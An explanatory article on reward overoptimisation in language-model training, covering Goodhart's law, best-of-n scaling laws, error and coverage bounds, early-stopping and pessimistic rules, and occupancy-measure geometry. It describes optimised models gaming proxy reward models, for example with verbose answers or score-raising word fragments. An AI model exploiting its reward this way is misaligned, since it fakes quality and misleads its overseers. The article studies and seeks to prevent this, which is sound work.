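# Stopping Early and Optimising Pessimistically When a Proxy Reward Has Bounded Error

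## Why can more optimisation of an imperfect reward make results worse?

Designers usually train AI systems with a reward, a number that scores how well the system has behaved. They want to maximise the true reward, but a computer can rarely evaluate it millions of times during training, so they optimise a computable substitute called a proxy reward. At first this improves the true reward too, but past some point the true reward may fall while the proxy score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. Some methods use a bound on the proxy's error to prevent this, either by stopping optimisation at a computed point or by optimising a cautious estimate of the reward.

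This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an exam. A student's marks normally track what the student understands, but if the stakes are high enough, some students start to cheat, which raises their marks without improving their understanding. Here understanding is the true reward and the mark is the proxy. The student's way of choosing what to do each evening, such as reading the chapter or hunting for a copy of the questions, is a policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

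The mark was a good measure of understanding for typical students. It failed because the pressure to score well led some of them to behave in ways that left marks and understanding no longer correlated.

For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the model itself, because it assigns a probability to every response to every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a typical example of training data. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source. The human rater prefers the second answer but doesn't score either one. Engineers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, so that preferred responses tend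 to score higher. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the unobserved true reward. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward does not change it. The engineers then use the reward model as the proxy and adjust the language model to score well on it.

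The rater may have preferred the second answer because it was correct, or because it was longer and more careful in tone. One comparison cannot show which, and a reward model that gives some credit to length and tone will still rank most ordinary pairs correctly. That credit starts to affect results under heavy optimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives examples including verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and responses that repeat rare word fragments that happen to raise the score.

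### How far the policy has moved

Researchers usually plot the rise and fall against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the reference policy π₀, from which optimisation started. The divergence measures how much optimisation has taken place. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If π produces only responses that make up a tenth of π₀'s output, and keeps their relative proportions, each of those responses is ten times as likely as it was under π₀. The divergence is then log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

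Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a proxy and requires no further training of the language model. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the proxy scores highest, so a larger n means harder optimisation. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. The formula can overstate the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the exact divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps growing. The exact divergence must level off when the reference policy has only a few distinct responses.

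### Noise alone does not explain the fall

Picking the highest of many noisy scores leads to the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the response with the highest proxy score out of a thousand is likely to be one that the proxy overrates, and drawing more candidates tends to increase the overestimate.

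Noise in the proxy can reduce the gains from optimisation without making results worse. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average true reward is then s · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). With equal variances, the average true reward is half the proxy score, so it still rises as the proxy score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this identity in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because the true reward fell in their experiments, they infer that either the noise took a more harmful form or something else caused the decline.

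The main suspected cause is how the reward model behaves outside its training data. Suppose that longer answers were always better among the responses it learned from. The fitted score then rises with length indefinitely, and optimisation pushes the policy towards lengths the training data never contained, where more text no longer improves the answer. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models produce very long answers when a short one would have been better. This kind of error is largest in the region that optimisation pushes the policy towards, so further optimisation can make answers worse, rather than just improve them less than the score suggests.

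The fall in true reward is common but not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues tested a wide range of small simulated environments with randomly drawn true and proxy rewards, and saw a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, for geometric reasons. For best-of-n sampling, Khalaf and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which may be a peak or a trough.

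### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

Tracing the curve with human raters would take an enormous number of labels, because the differences are small and must be measured at many points. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size) and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 family against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way, on a scale where the starting policy averages zero and gold scores have unit variance.

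One of the questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's, which is a reminder that the gold model is only a stand-in for true quality. The gold score for a single question can move up and down like this as n grows, and the clean rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

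For that average, Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas, with d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α controls the initial gain, and β controls the strength of the decline. Both are fitted separately for each of the two methods.

The best-of-n curve, αd − βd², has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β. The gold score falls back to its starting value of zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches at n ≈ 148. The gold score there is 1, one standard deviation above the start. The same calculation for reinforcement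 learning puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height βd. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable effect, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Gao and colleagues also tried the usual precaution of subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the proxy reward during training. In their set-up, this only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, though they suspected that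 the result was sensitive to their training settings.

These measurements come from 2022 models, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might break down for systems capable of manipulating the proxy. The general shape has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This growth is slow, since going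 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

### Why nobody can simply stop at the peak

Anyone who knew α and β could compute the peak and stop there. But fitting them requires gold scores at a range of distances, and outside the laboratory there is no gold model to produce those scores. The proxy score can't show where the peak is, because it can rise both before and after it. Borrowing coefficients from another project is risky, because they change with the size of the reward model, the amount of data and the method of optimisation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design also leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. A rater may, for example, choose an answer that only looks right.

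Collecting some true scores partly solves the problem. Khalaf and colleagues find the best n from a one-time calibration set in which every response has both a proxy score and a true one. They suggest using a stronger, more expensive model to provide the true scores. This is practical in many cases, but that model is itself a proxy, so the calibration is only as good as its scores.

### Stopping rules and pessimistic rules

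The alternative is to reason from how wrong the proxy could be. A stopping rule still optimises the proxy along the usual path away from the reference policy, but before each step it checks whether continuing would lower any true reward compatible with the assumed error. If it would, optimisation stops.

A pessimistic rule scores each policy by the lowest true reward that the assumed error permits, instead of by the proxy reward, and picks the policy with the highest score. Suppose the proxy gives response A 5 points with an error of at most 1, and response B 9 points with an error of at most 6. Plain optimisation picks B. The pessimistic rule picks A, because A is worth at least 4 and B might be worth only 3. Early stopping and the pessimistic rule can select different policies even with the same information about the error, because early stopping chooses only among the policies reached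 during optimisation, whereas the pessimistic rule can choose among all policies.

A rule that leaves the reference policy unchanged cannot lower the true reward by overoptimising, but the policy it returns may be much worse than the best one available. Theorists therefore also judge a rule by its regret, which is the true reward of a comparison policy, usually the best one available, minus the true reward of the policy that the rule returns.

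Both approaches need some knowledge of the proxy's error. Without it, the true reward could be the proxy with its sign reversed, and every increase in the proxy would lower the true reward. This knowledge can be a limit on the error at each response, on the average error, or on the angle between the two rewards when they are treated as vectors. If the limit is too small, the guarantee may not hold. Karwowski and colleagues note that their stopping rule can, in the worst case, do as much damage as optimisation without any precaution if the angle it is given is too small. Too large an angle is safe, but it makes the rule stop sooner than necessary and miss some of the true reward it could have gained.

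## What does it mean to say that a proxy's error is bounded?

A limit of 0.01 on a proxy's error guarantees a regret of at most 0.02 if the limit holds for every response. If it holds only on average, over the responses that the reference policy usually gives, optimising the proxy can still lose almost all the available true reward.

### When the limit holds for every response

Suppose every response's proxy score is within e of its true reward. Let a be the response with the highest true reward and b the response with the highest proxy score, which an optimiser picks. The true reward of b is at least its proxy score minus e. And b's proxy score is at least a's, which is at least a's true reward minus e. So the regret, which is the true reward lost by picking b instead of a, is at most 2e. If e = 0.05, the regret is at most 0.1. It equals 0.1 when a's true reward is 0.50, b's is 0.40, both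 have a proxy score of 0.45, and the optimiser breaks the tie in favour of b.

The same argument limits the damage from overoptimisation. If the proxy score rises between two points in training, the true reward can fall by at most 2e between them.

In a task with many steps, theorists usually discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. An error of at most e at each step then adds up to at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ), and the regret is at most twice that. With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 10. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100, so this is a tenth of the range, the same fraction as a regret of 0.1 in a single step. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), a paper on inferring rewards from recorded behaviour, proves that in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting,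 the regret is at most twice the sum of the largest errors at each step. A hundred steps with errors of at most 0.05 therefore also give a bound of 10.

When the error limit e is the same for every response, a pessimistic rule subtracts e from every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The rule can change the choice only if the limit varies from one response to another.

It is hard to know whether such a limit holds. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten fragments, so nobody can check the proxy on all of them. Engineers can only measure the proxy's error on a sample, which usually comes from the reference policy or one close to it.

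### When the limit holds only on average

The usual measure is therefore an average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) averages the squared difference between proxy and true reward for a given prompt over responses from the reference policy. This gives the mean squared error, m. Its square root, the root-mean-square error, is on the same scale as the rewards. Even m is hard to measure in practice. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) points out that human comparisons don't usually reveal it directly, because a rater only indicates which response is better.

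Suppose the reference policy gives one response with probability 0.0001. The proxy scores this response 1, but its true reward is 0. The proxy scores every other response correctly, and the best of them has a true reward of 0.99. The mean squared error is 0.0001 × 1² = 0.0001, so the root-mean-square error is 0.01, which is excellent for a reward model by the usual standards. But the response with a true reward of 0 has the highest proxy score, so a policy that maximises the proxy always gives that response and has a regret of 0.99.

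Testing would probably miss the flaw. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference policy has about a 90% chance of not containing the bad response, in which case the measured error is zero. But best-of-n sampling returns the bad response whenever it is among the n candidates, which happens about 1% of the time at n = 100 and 63% of the time at n = 10,000.

### How far a new policy can magnify the error

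The average error was small because the reference policy rarely gave the bad response, and optimisation made the response common. The coverage coefficient measures this kind of change. For a new policy π and reference policy π₀, it is

C = the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses y drawn from π.

If the two policies are identical, C is 1. If π gives only responses that make up a tenth of π₀'s output, and keeps their relative proportions, C is 10. If π always gives a single response that has probability 0.0001 under π₀, C is 10,000. If π ever gives a response that π₀ never gives, C is infinite. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, so it is zero when the two policies are identical.

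The coefficient converts an error under the old policy into a limit on the error under the new one. Write w(y) for the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) and δ(y) for the proxy's error on y. The average of δ over responses from π equals the average of w · δ over responses from π₀, because the ratio corrects for the difference in how often each response occurs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is never larger than the square root of the average of w² times the square root of the average of δ². The average of w² under π₀ is C, and the average of δ² is m. So

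average error under π ≤ √(C · m).

For the worthless response, the bound is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which equals the average error of the maximising policy. The bound is exact here because w and δ are nonzero only at that response. In general, Cauchy–Schwarz gives equality when w is proportional to δ, which means that the new policy has raised the probability of each response in proportion to how much the proxy overrates it. Optimising the proxy can move a policy towards this case without targeting the errors, because it tends to raise the probability of high-scoring responses whether or not their scores are accurate.

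Tang and colleagues prove the same inequality with an average over prompts as well. Their "coverage coefficient" is the square root of C. They also separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of a new policy, which is useful because a reward model can become less reliable before the policy changes. For example, if 1% of the training prompts concern medicine but 10% of users' prompts do, that difference alone multiplies the limit on the error by about 1.35.

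Regret measures how much worse the policy returned by the rule is than some better policy. If the returned policy's proxy score is at least as high as the better policy's, the regret is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the better policy plus the amount by which it overrates the returned one. Each amount is at most √(C · m), where C is the value for that policy. Optimisation can make the returned policy's C enormous, as in the example. If the rule considers only policies with C up to 100, and the root-mean-square error is 0.01, each amount is at most 0.1, so the regret is at most 0.2 against any policy within the same limit. In the example, a policy within this limit can give the worthless response just under 10% of the time.

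Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can do much better with the same information. For any rule that relies on sampled responses, their probabilities and their proxy scores, and any attainable coverage level C of at least 16, there is a case in which the regret is at least a quarter of √(C · m). To see where the quarter comes from, suppose the rare response has a proxy score of 1, and every other response has a proxy score and true value of 0.5. The rare response may truly be worth 1 or 0, since both are compatible with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01. A rule that picks it with probability q loses 0.5(1 − q) if it is worth 1 and 0.5q if it is worth 0. The larger loss is always at least 0.25, which is a quarter of √(C · m) since √(C · m) is 1 here.

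Bounds for other settings contain similar factors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) shows that the regret in a discounted task is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times a distance between the two rewards, where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K is at least as large as the highest ratio between how often an optimal policy makes a transition and how often that transition occurs in the data that define the distance. K is stricter than C because C averages the ratio, so a few extreme ratios matter less if the policy seldom gives the responses that have them.

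Collecting better data can reduce the bound without restricting the policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret by the error of a corrected reward and a coverage factor. The error is bounded if the rewards are, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. To keep that factor small, the proposed method chooses which responses to send for true labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead reuses the original comparisons. It periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to examples that the policy has become more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot experiments, but reweighting can't help with a response that the original data don't contain, which was the problem in the worked example.

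### When low training error is enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) examines when a low average error guarantees low regret. If the data distribution is fixed and gives every state and action some probability, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But however low an error level is set in advance, under some data distributions a reward model can meet it and still lead to a policy with high regret.

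The two results are compatible. If the least likely response has probability p, the error on any response is at most √(m/p), so a small enough mean squared error m limits the error on every response. With p = 0.0001, keeping every error below 0.05 requires a root-mean-square error of 0.0005, which is strict but imaginable. But a language model may have 10⁴⁷ possible responses, at least one of which must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less. The root-mean-square error would then have to be about 10⁻²⁵, which makes the guarantee useless in practice, though still true.

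Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist with regularisation, which is usually a KL penalty. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(proxy score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β = 1 and a worthless response has a reference probability of one in a million and a proxy score of 20, while the proxy scores all other responses correctly, between 0 and 1. The worthless response gets a weight of 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or about 485, and all the others together get at most 2.7. The regularised policy therefore gives the worthless response more than 99% of the time, although the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference probabilities is only 0.02. A larger β would prevent this, but an even rarer response with an even higher score would then cause the same problem.

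This example needs a score far outside the range of the others. Such scores are less rare when the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if proxy scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

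Suppose a score exceeds any large x with probability 1/x³, so that scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 increases the average score by about 10 or more, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The policy behaves as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, so the true reward hardly changes unless the rare responses are also extraordinarily good. Its coverage coefficient is about 10⁸. KL divergence takes the logarithm of each probability ratio, so a huge increase in a tiny probability adds little to it. Chi-squared divergence counts the ratio in full, so a limit on it would have ruled this policy out.

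Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. To see whether heavy or light tails are more realistic, they examined the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Of two tests on random text, one also gave roughly normal scores and the other was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but producing the best example in 1% of responses would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Both reward models date from 2023, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors. They also concede that error and true reward are probably not independent in practice, so their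 proof may not apply even where the tails are light.

### A limit that grows with distance

If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, a KL divergence of d nats can change the average error by at most M√(d/2), so a small divergence limits the damage. Wahi (2026) derives this bound in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on how far two distributions can differ. With M = 1, the bound is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it is 1, the whole range, so it no longer excludes anything. By the standard formula, best-of-n sampling reaches 2 nats at about n = 20.

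Wahi also proposes a more general assumption, a common error envelope. This is a non-decreasing function ε(d) such that the proxy's average error on any policy at distance d from the reference policy is at most ε(d). If a method can't move the policy further than D, the proxy's average error on any policy the method produces is at most ε(D). The Cauchy–Schwarz bound has the same form, with C as the measure of distance and √(C · m) as the envelope. An envelope is attractive because it is a weaker assumption than a uniform limit and could be much tighter near the reference policy, where the data are. But it has to be estimated for the particular reward model, which Wahi leaves as a separate empirical problem.

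An envelope is also only an upper limit, so a policy that has moved further from the starting policy may have a smaller average error. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless. The proxy overrates the second by 1 and scores the others correctly, so the starting policy's average error is 1/3. Raising the first output's probability to 0.7 and splitting the rest equally moves the policy by 0.28 nats and lowers the average error to 0.15. Raising the second output's probability to 0.4 by taking probability from the third moves the policy by only 0.013 nats but increases the average error to 0.4.

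A larger example, also Wahi's, has five outputs and two alternative proxies:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The largest error is 0.9 for both proxies, so a uniform bound doesn't distinguish them, but the root-mean-square error is about 0.13 for proxy A and 0.64 for proxy B. The starting policy has an average true reward of about 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n sampling first raises this to about 0.68, mostly by finding c more often, and then lowers it towards 0.10 as e is selected more often. Under proxy B, the true reward falls from the start, because the error is on the most common output. The average error under the reference policy correctly ranks B as the worse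 proxy for light optimisation, but is little help in predicting the fall in true reward when A is optimised heavily.

### Errors that do no harm, or help

A large error is an even less reliable sign of harm than a small error is of safety. A proxy that scores every response exactly one point too high has a large error by any of these measures, but it ranks all responses correctly and optimising it does no damage.

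*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors can be harmless, or even useful, when they change the ranking. The paper studies policy gradient training, in which small repeated updates make responses with above-average scores more likely. In the simplest version of its model, each response has a number called a logit, which determines its probability. The logit grows at a rate equal to the response's current probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score.

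Underrating a response that already scores below average therefore usually makes little difference, unless that response is the best one. Errors on very improbable responses matter little too, because the probability multiplies their effect. Shang and colleagues' result covers training up to some time T, and the probability below which an error is negligible shrinks exponentially as T grows. In the worked example, an error on one very rare response still ruined everything, because a policy that fully maximises the proxy will find that response however improbable it is.

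The beneficial errors are on mediocre responses. Suppose the best response is worth 1 and has a starting probability of 0.001, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 0.1, and all the others are worth −1. The average is −0.818. If training uses the true reward, the mediocre response's logit initially grows at 0.1 × 1.618 and the best one's at 0.001 × 1.818, which is 89 times slower. The policy first settles on the mediocre response, where the updates become tiny, and can stay there for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved has no upper limit as the starting probability of the best response shrinks, and their simulations with the same three reward values show the delay. This helpful error of 1.8 on a common response is far larger, by any average, than the error in the worked example.

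The proof concerns the speed of optimisation for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact updates. Because the proxy still ranks the best response first, unlimited optimisation would reach the same result with or without the error. There is some evidence that the idea also applies to real language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. When one requirement was initially much easier for the model, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could lead it to learn both.

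They also adjusted the usual test of a reward model, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly, to ignore mistakes on responses scoring below the policy's average. In experiments with four language models and 13 reward models, the adjusted test typically predicted improvement in a stand-in for the true reward better than the usual test did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so knowing which kinds of error are harmless in theory has so far helped only modestly in choosing a reward model.

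### Is Goodhart's law about approximation at all?

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues assumes a limit on the angle between the two rewards. In an online discussion of their paper, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law concerns failures of generalisation rather than approximation. If a proxy is within e of the true reward everywhere, maximising it loses at most 2e of true reward, as shown above, so a small e rules out a large loss. In the familiar examples, the proxy is not even roughly right outside the conditions in which somebody chose it. A colonial government pays for dead snakes, and people start breeding snakes. Soviet planners reward factories for the number of nails they make, and get huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. On this view, assuming that the proxy is close to the true reward excludes the cases that Goodhart's law describes.

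One author replied that the objection depends on how one measures closeness. The paper uses an angle that gives equal weight to every state and action, including those no ordinary policy would visit. Paying for dead snakes looks like a good proxy if one considers only what people did before the bounty, which was to hunt wild snakes, but much worse if snake farms count equally. The two rewards are therefore close on the usual behaviour but not by the paper's measure, and a small angle already implies that the proxy generalises reasonably well. The author accepted that the results are therefore useful mainly where someone can estimate the angle, and that many of the quantities involved are hard to estimate.

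The reply answers the objection that the framework can't represent the snake bounty, but the difficulty Wentworth raised remains. A sample of ordinary behaviour gives evidence about the average error under the reference policy, but the limit that would make optimisation safe has to cover behaviour nobody has sampled yet. Weighting every combination of state and action equally also still limits only an average. In a task with a million combinations, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows the proxy to be wrong by one point on 100 of them. Whether that matters depends on whether a policy can spend most of its time in those 100.

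## Why does true reward rise and then fall in a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process describes where each action leads, which determines how much time a policy can spend in a given state. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor γ and a probability of starting in each state. Each action in each state has a reward and a probability of leading to each possible next state. The next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

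Karwowski and colleagues use Markov decision processes to explain how the true reward can fall even though both reward functions stay fixed throughout training. At first, optimisation raises both rewards. Once it reaches the limits of what any policy can achieve, it may be able to raise the proxy only by lowering the true reward.

### Every policy is a point in a polytope

Imagine a courier who is either at home or at a shop, and who can either stay or move to the other place. The courier starts at home, and γ = 0.5. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

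η(s, a) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ · P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t).

A courier who moves to the shop and then stays there has an occupancy of 1 for moving from home, and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 for staying at the shop. For any policy, the occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here.

| Policy | Stay at home | Move from home | Stay at shop | Move from shop |
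|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the shop, then stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always move | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A policy's return, its expected total discounted reward, is the dot product η · R, which is the sum of each entry of η multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If the reward is −1 for moving from home, 3 for staying at the shop, and 0 for the other two actions, the three policies have returns of 0, 2 and −4/3.

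The occupancy measure also determines the policy in every state the policy visits. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) shows that the probability of an action in such a state is the action's entry divided by the total for that state. (Karwowski and colleagues print this formula with an extra factor of 1 − γ, which would stop the probabilities from adding up to 1.) In states the policy never visits, its choices don't affect the occupancy measure. For example, a courier who always stays at home has the same occupancy measure whatever they would have done at the shop.

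Four numbers form the occupancy measure of some policy if none is negative and, in each state, the total occupancy equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the occupancy that flows in from the previous step. This second condition gives one linear equation per state, and it rules out many lists because the courier can't stay at the shop without first going there. Together, the conditions define a convex polytope, which is a polygon or its equivalent in more dimensions, with flat faces and no dents. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S||A| entries and |S| equations, so the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The courier's polytope has two dimensions and is a triangle whose corners are the three rows of the table.

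The corners are always deterministic policies, which never choose at random. Suppose a courier tosses a fair coin every evening at home to decide whether to move, and stays at the shop once there. The occupancy measure is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0), in the order of the table. Subtracting a third of the "always stay" row leaves (0, 2/3, 2/3, 0), which is two thirds of the second row. The coin-tossing policy is therefore a weighted average of two deterministic ones, so it is not a corner.

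Karwowski and colleagues prove that this works for every policy. They choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the random policy also uses, and subtract the largest multiple of its occupancy measure from the random policy's that leaves no entry negative. At least one entry drops to zero. The remainder, scaled back up, still satisfies the flow equations, so it is the occupancy measure of a policy with fewer random choices. Repeating this step eventually removes all the randomness.

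The fair coin gave weights of one third and two thirds rather than a half each because the courier who tosses it every evening soon ends up at the shop. Return is a complicated function of a policy's probabilities but a linear function of its occupancy measure, so the geometry is simpler in the polytope. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so fully optimising a proxy leads to a deterministic policy, apart from ties. On the way there, the path meets faces of the polytope, where one entry of the occupancy measure has reached zero, meaning that the policy has stopped taking some action in some state.

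### The angle between two rewards

A reward is also a list with one number for each action in each state, so it is a vector in the same space. But part of that vector may have no effect on which policy is better. For example, potential shaping assigns any number φ(s) to each state and adds γ · φ(next state) − φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for −φ(starting state), which no policy can influence.

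With φ = 4 at the shop and 0 at home, shaping changes the courier's rewards from (0, −1, 3, 0) to (0, 1, 1, −4). The three policies still have returns of 0, 2 and −4/3. Yet the angle between the two reward vectors is about 81 degrees, which would make them seem very different.

The projected angle avoids this problem. Karwowski and colleagues project each reward onto the space of directions in which occupancy measures can differ, as a lamp directly overhead casts a stick's shadow on the floor. If A is the matrix of the flow equations and I is the identity matrix, the projection is M = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A. It removes exactly the part of a reward that potential shaping can add. The projected angle is the angle between MR₀ and MR₁, where R₀ is the true reward and R₁ is the proxy. It is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, as the courier's two rewards do, and 180 degrees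 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the angle.

### Straight up, then along the ceiling

Steepest ascent is an idealised form of optimisation that always moves the occupancy measure in the achievable direction that raises the proxy most per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, that direction is MR₁. If the projected angle is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, at a rate proportional to the angle's cosine. When the path hits a face, it follows the component of MR₁ along that face. It continues from face to face until no achievable direction improves the proxy.

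A two-dimensional example shows how this can make the true reward fall. The proxy and true reward are vectors of length 1, with the proxy pointing straight up and the true reward leaning 30 degrees to the left. The path starts inside the polytope and moves straight up until it meets a boundary that slopes up to the right. It can then increase the proxy reward only by moving right along the boundary, away from the direction of the true reward.

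| Part of the path | Proxy gain per unit of distance | True gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ceiling | 1 | 0.866 |
| Along a ceiling rising at 20 degrees | 0.342 | −0.174 |
| Along a ceiling rising at 40 degrees | 0.643 | 0.174 |

Suppose the path climbs 2 units and then slides 5 units along the 20-degree ceiling. The proxy rises throughout, from 0 to 2 to 3.71, but the true reward rises by 1.73 and then falls by 0.87, losing half its gain. Along a ceiling of slope s, the true reward changes by sin(s − 30°) per unit of distance, so it falls only if the ceiling is flatter than 30 degrees. Along the 40-degree ceiling, it keeps rising.

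The slope of the ceiling equals the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the ceiling. Karwowski and colleagues' general condition is that the true reward can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to that face. This condition is not sufficient, because the direction in which the true reward leans also matters. If the true reward had leaned 30 degrees to the right, it would have risen by 0.766 per unit along the 20-degree ceiling.

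The exam example from the beginning shows such a ceiling in practice. Each evening a student idles, reads or hunts for a copy of the questions. These are worth 0, 2 and 3 in marks, but 0, 2 and 0 in understanding. The student starts by spending a third of the evenings on each. Steepest ascent on marks cuts idling and shifts the time to the other two, mostly to hunting. When idling reaches zero, the student reads on 40% of evenings and hunts on 60%. Understanding has risen from 0.67 to 0.8 because the student reads more often. With no idle evenings left, the student can raise marks further only by replacing reading with hunting, and understanding falls to zero.

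### Why small differences in the proxy can matter

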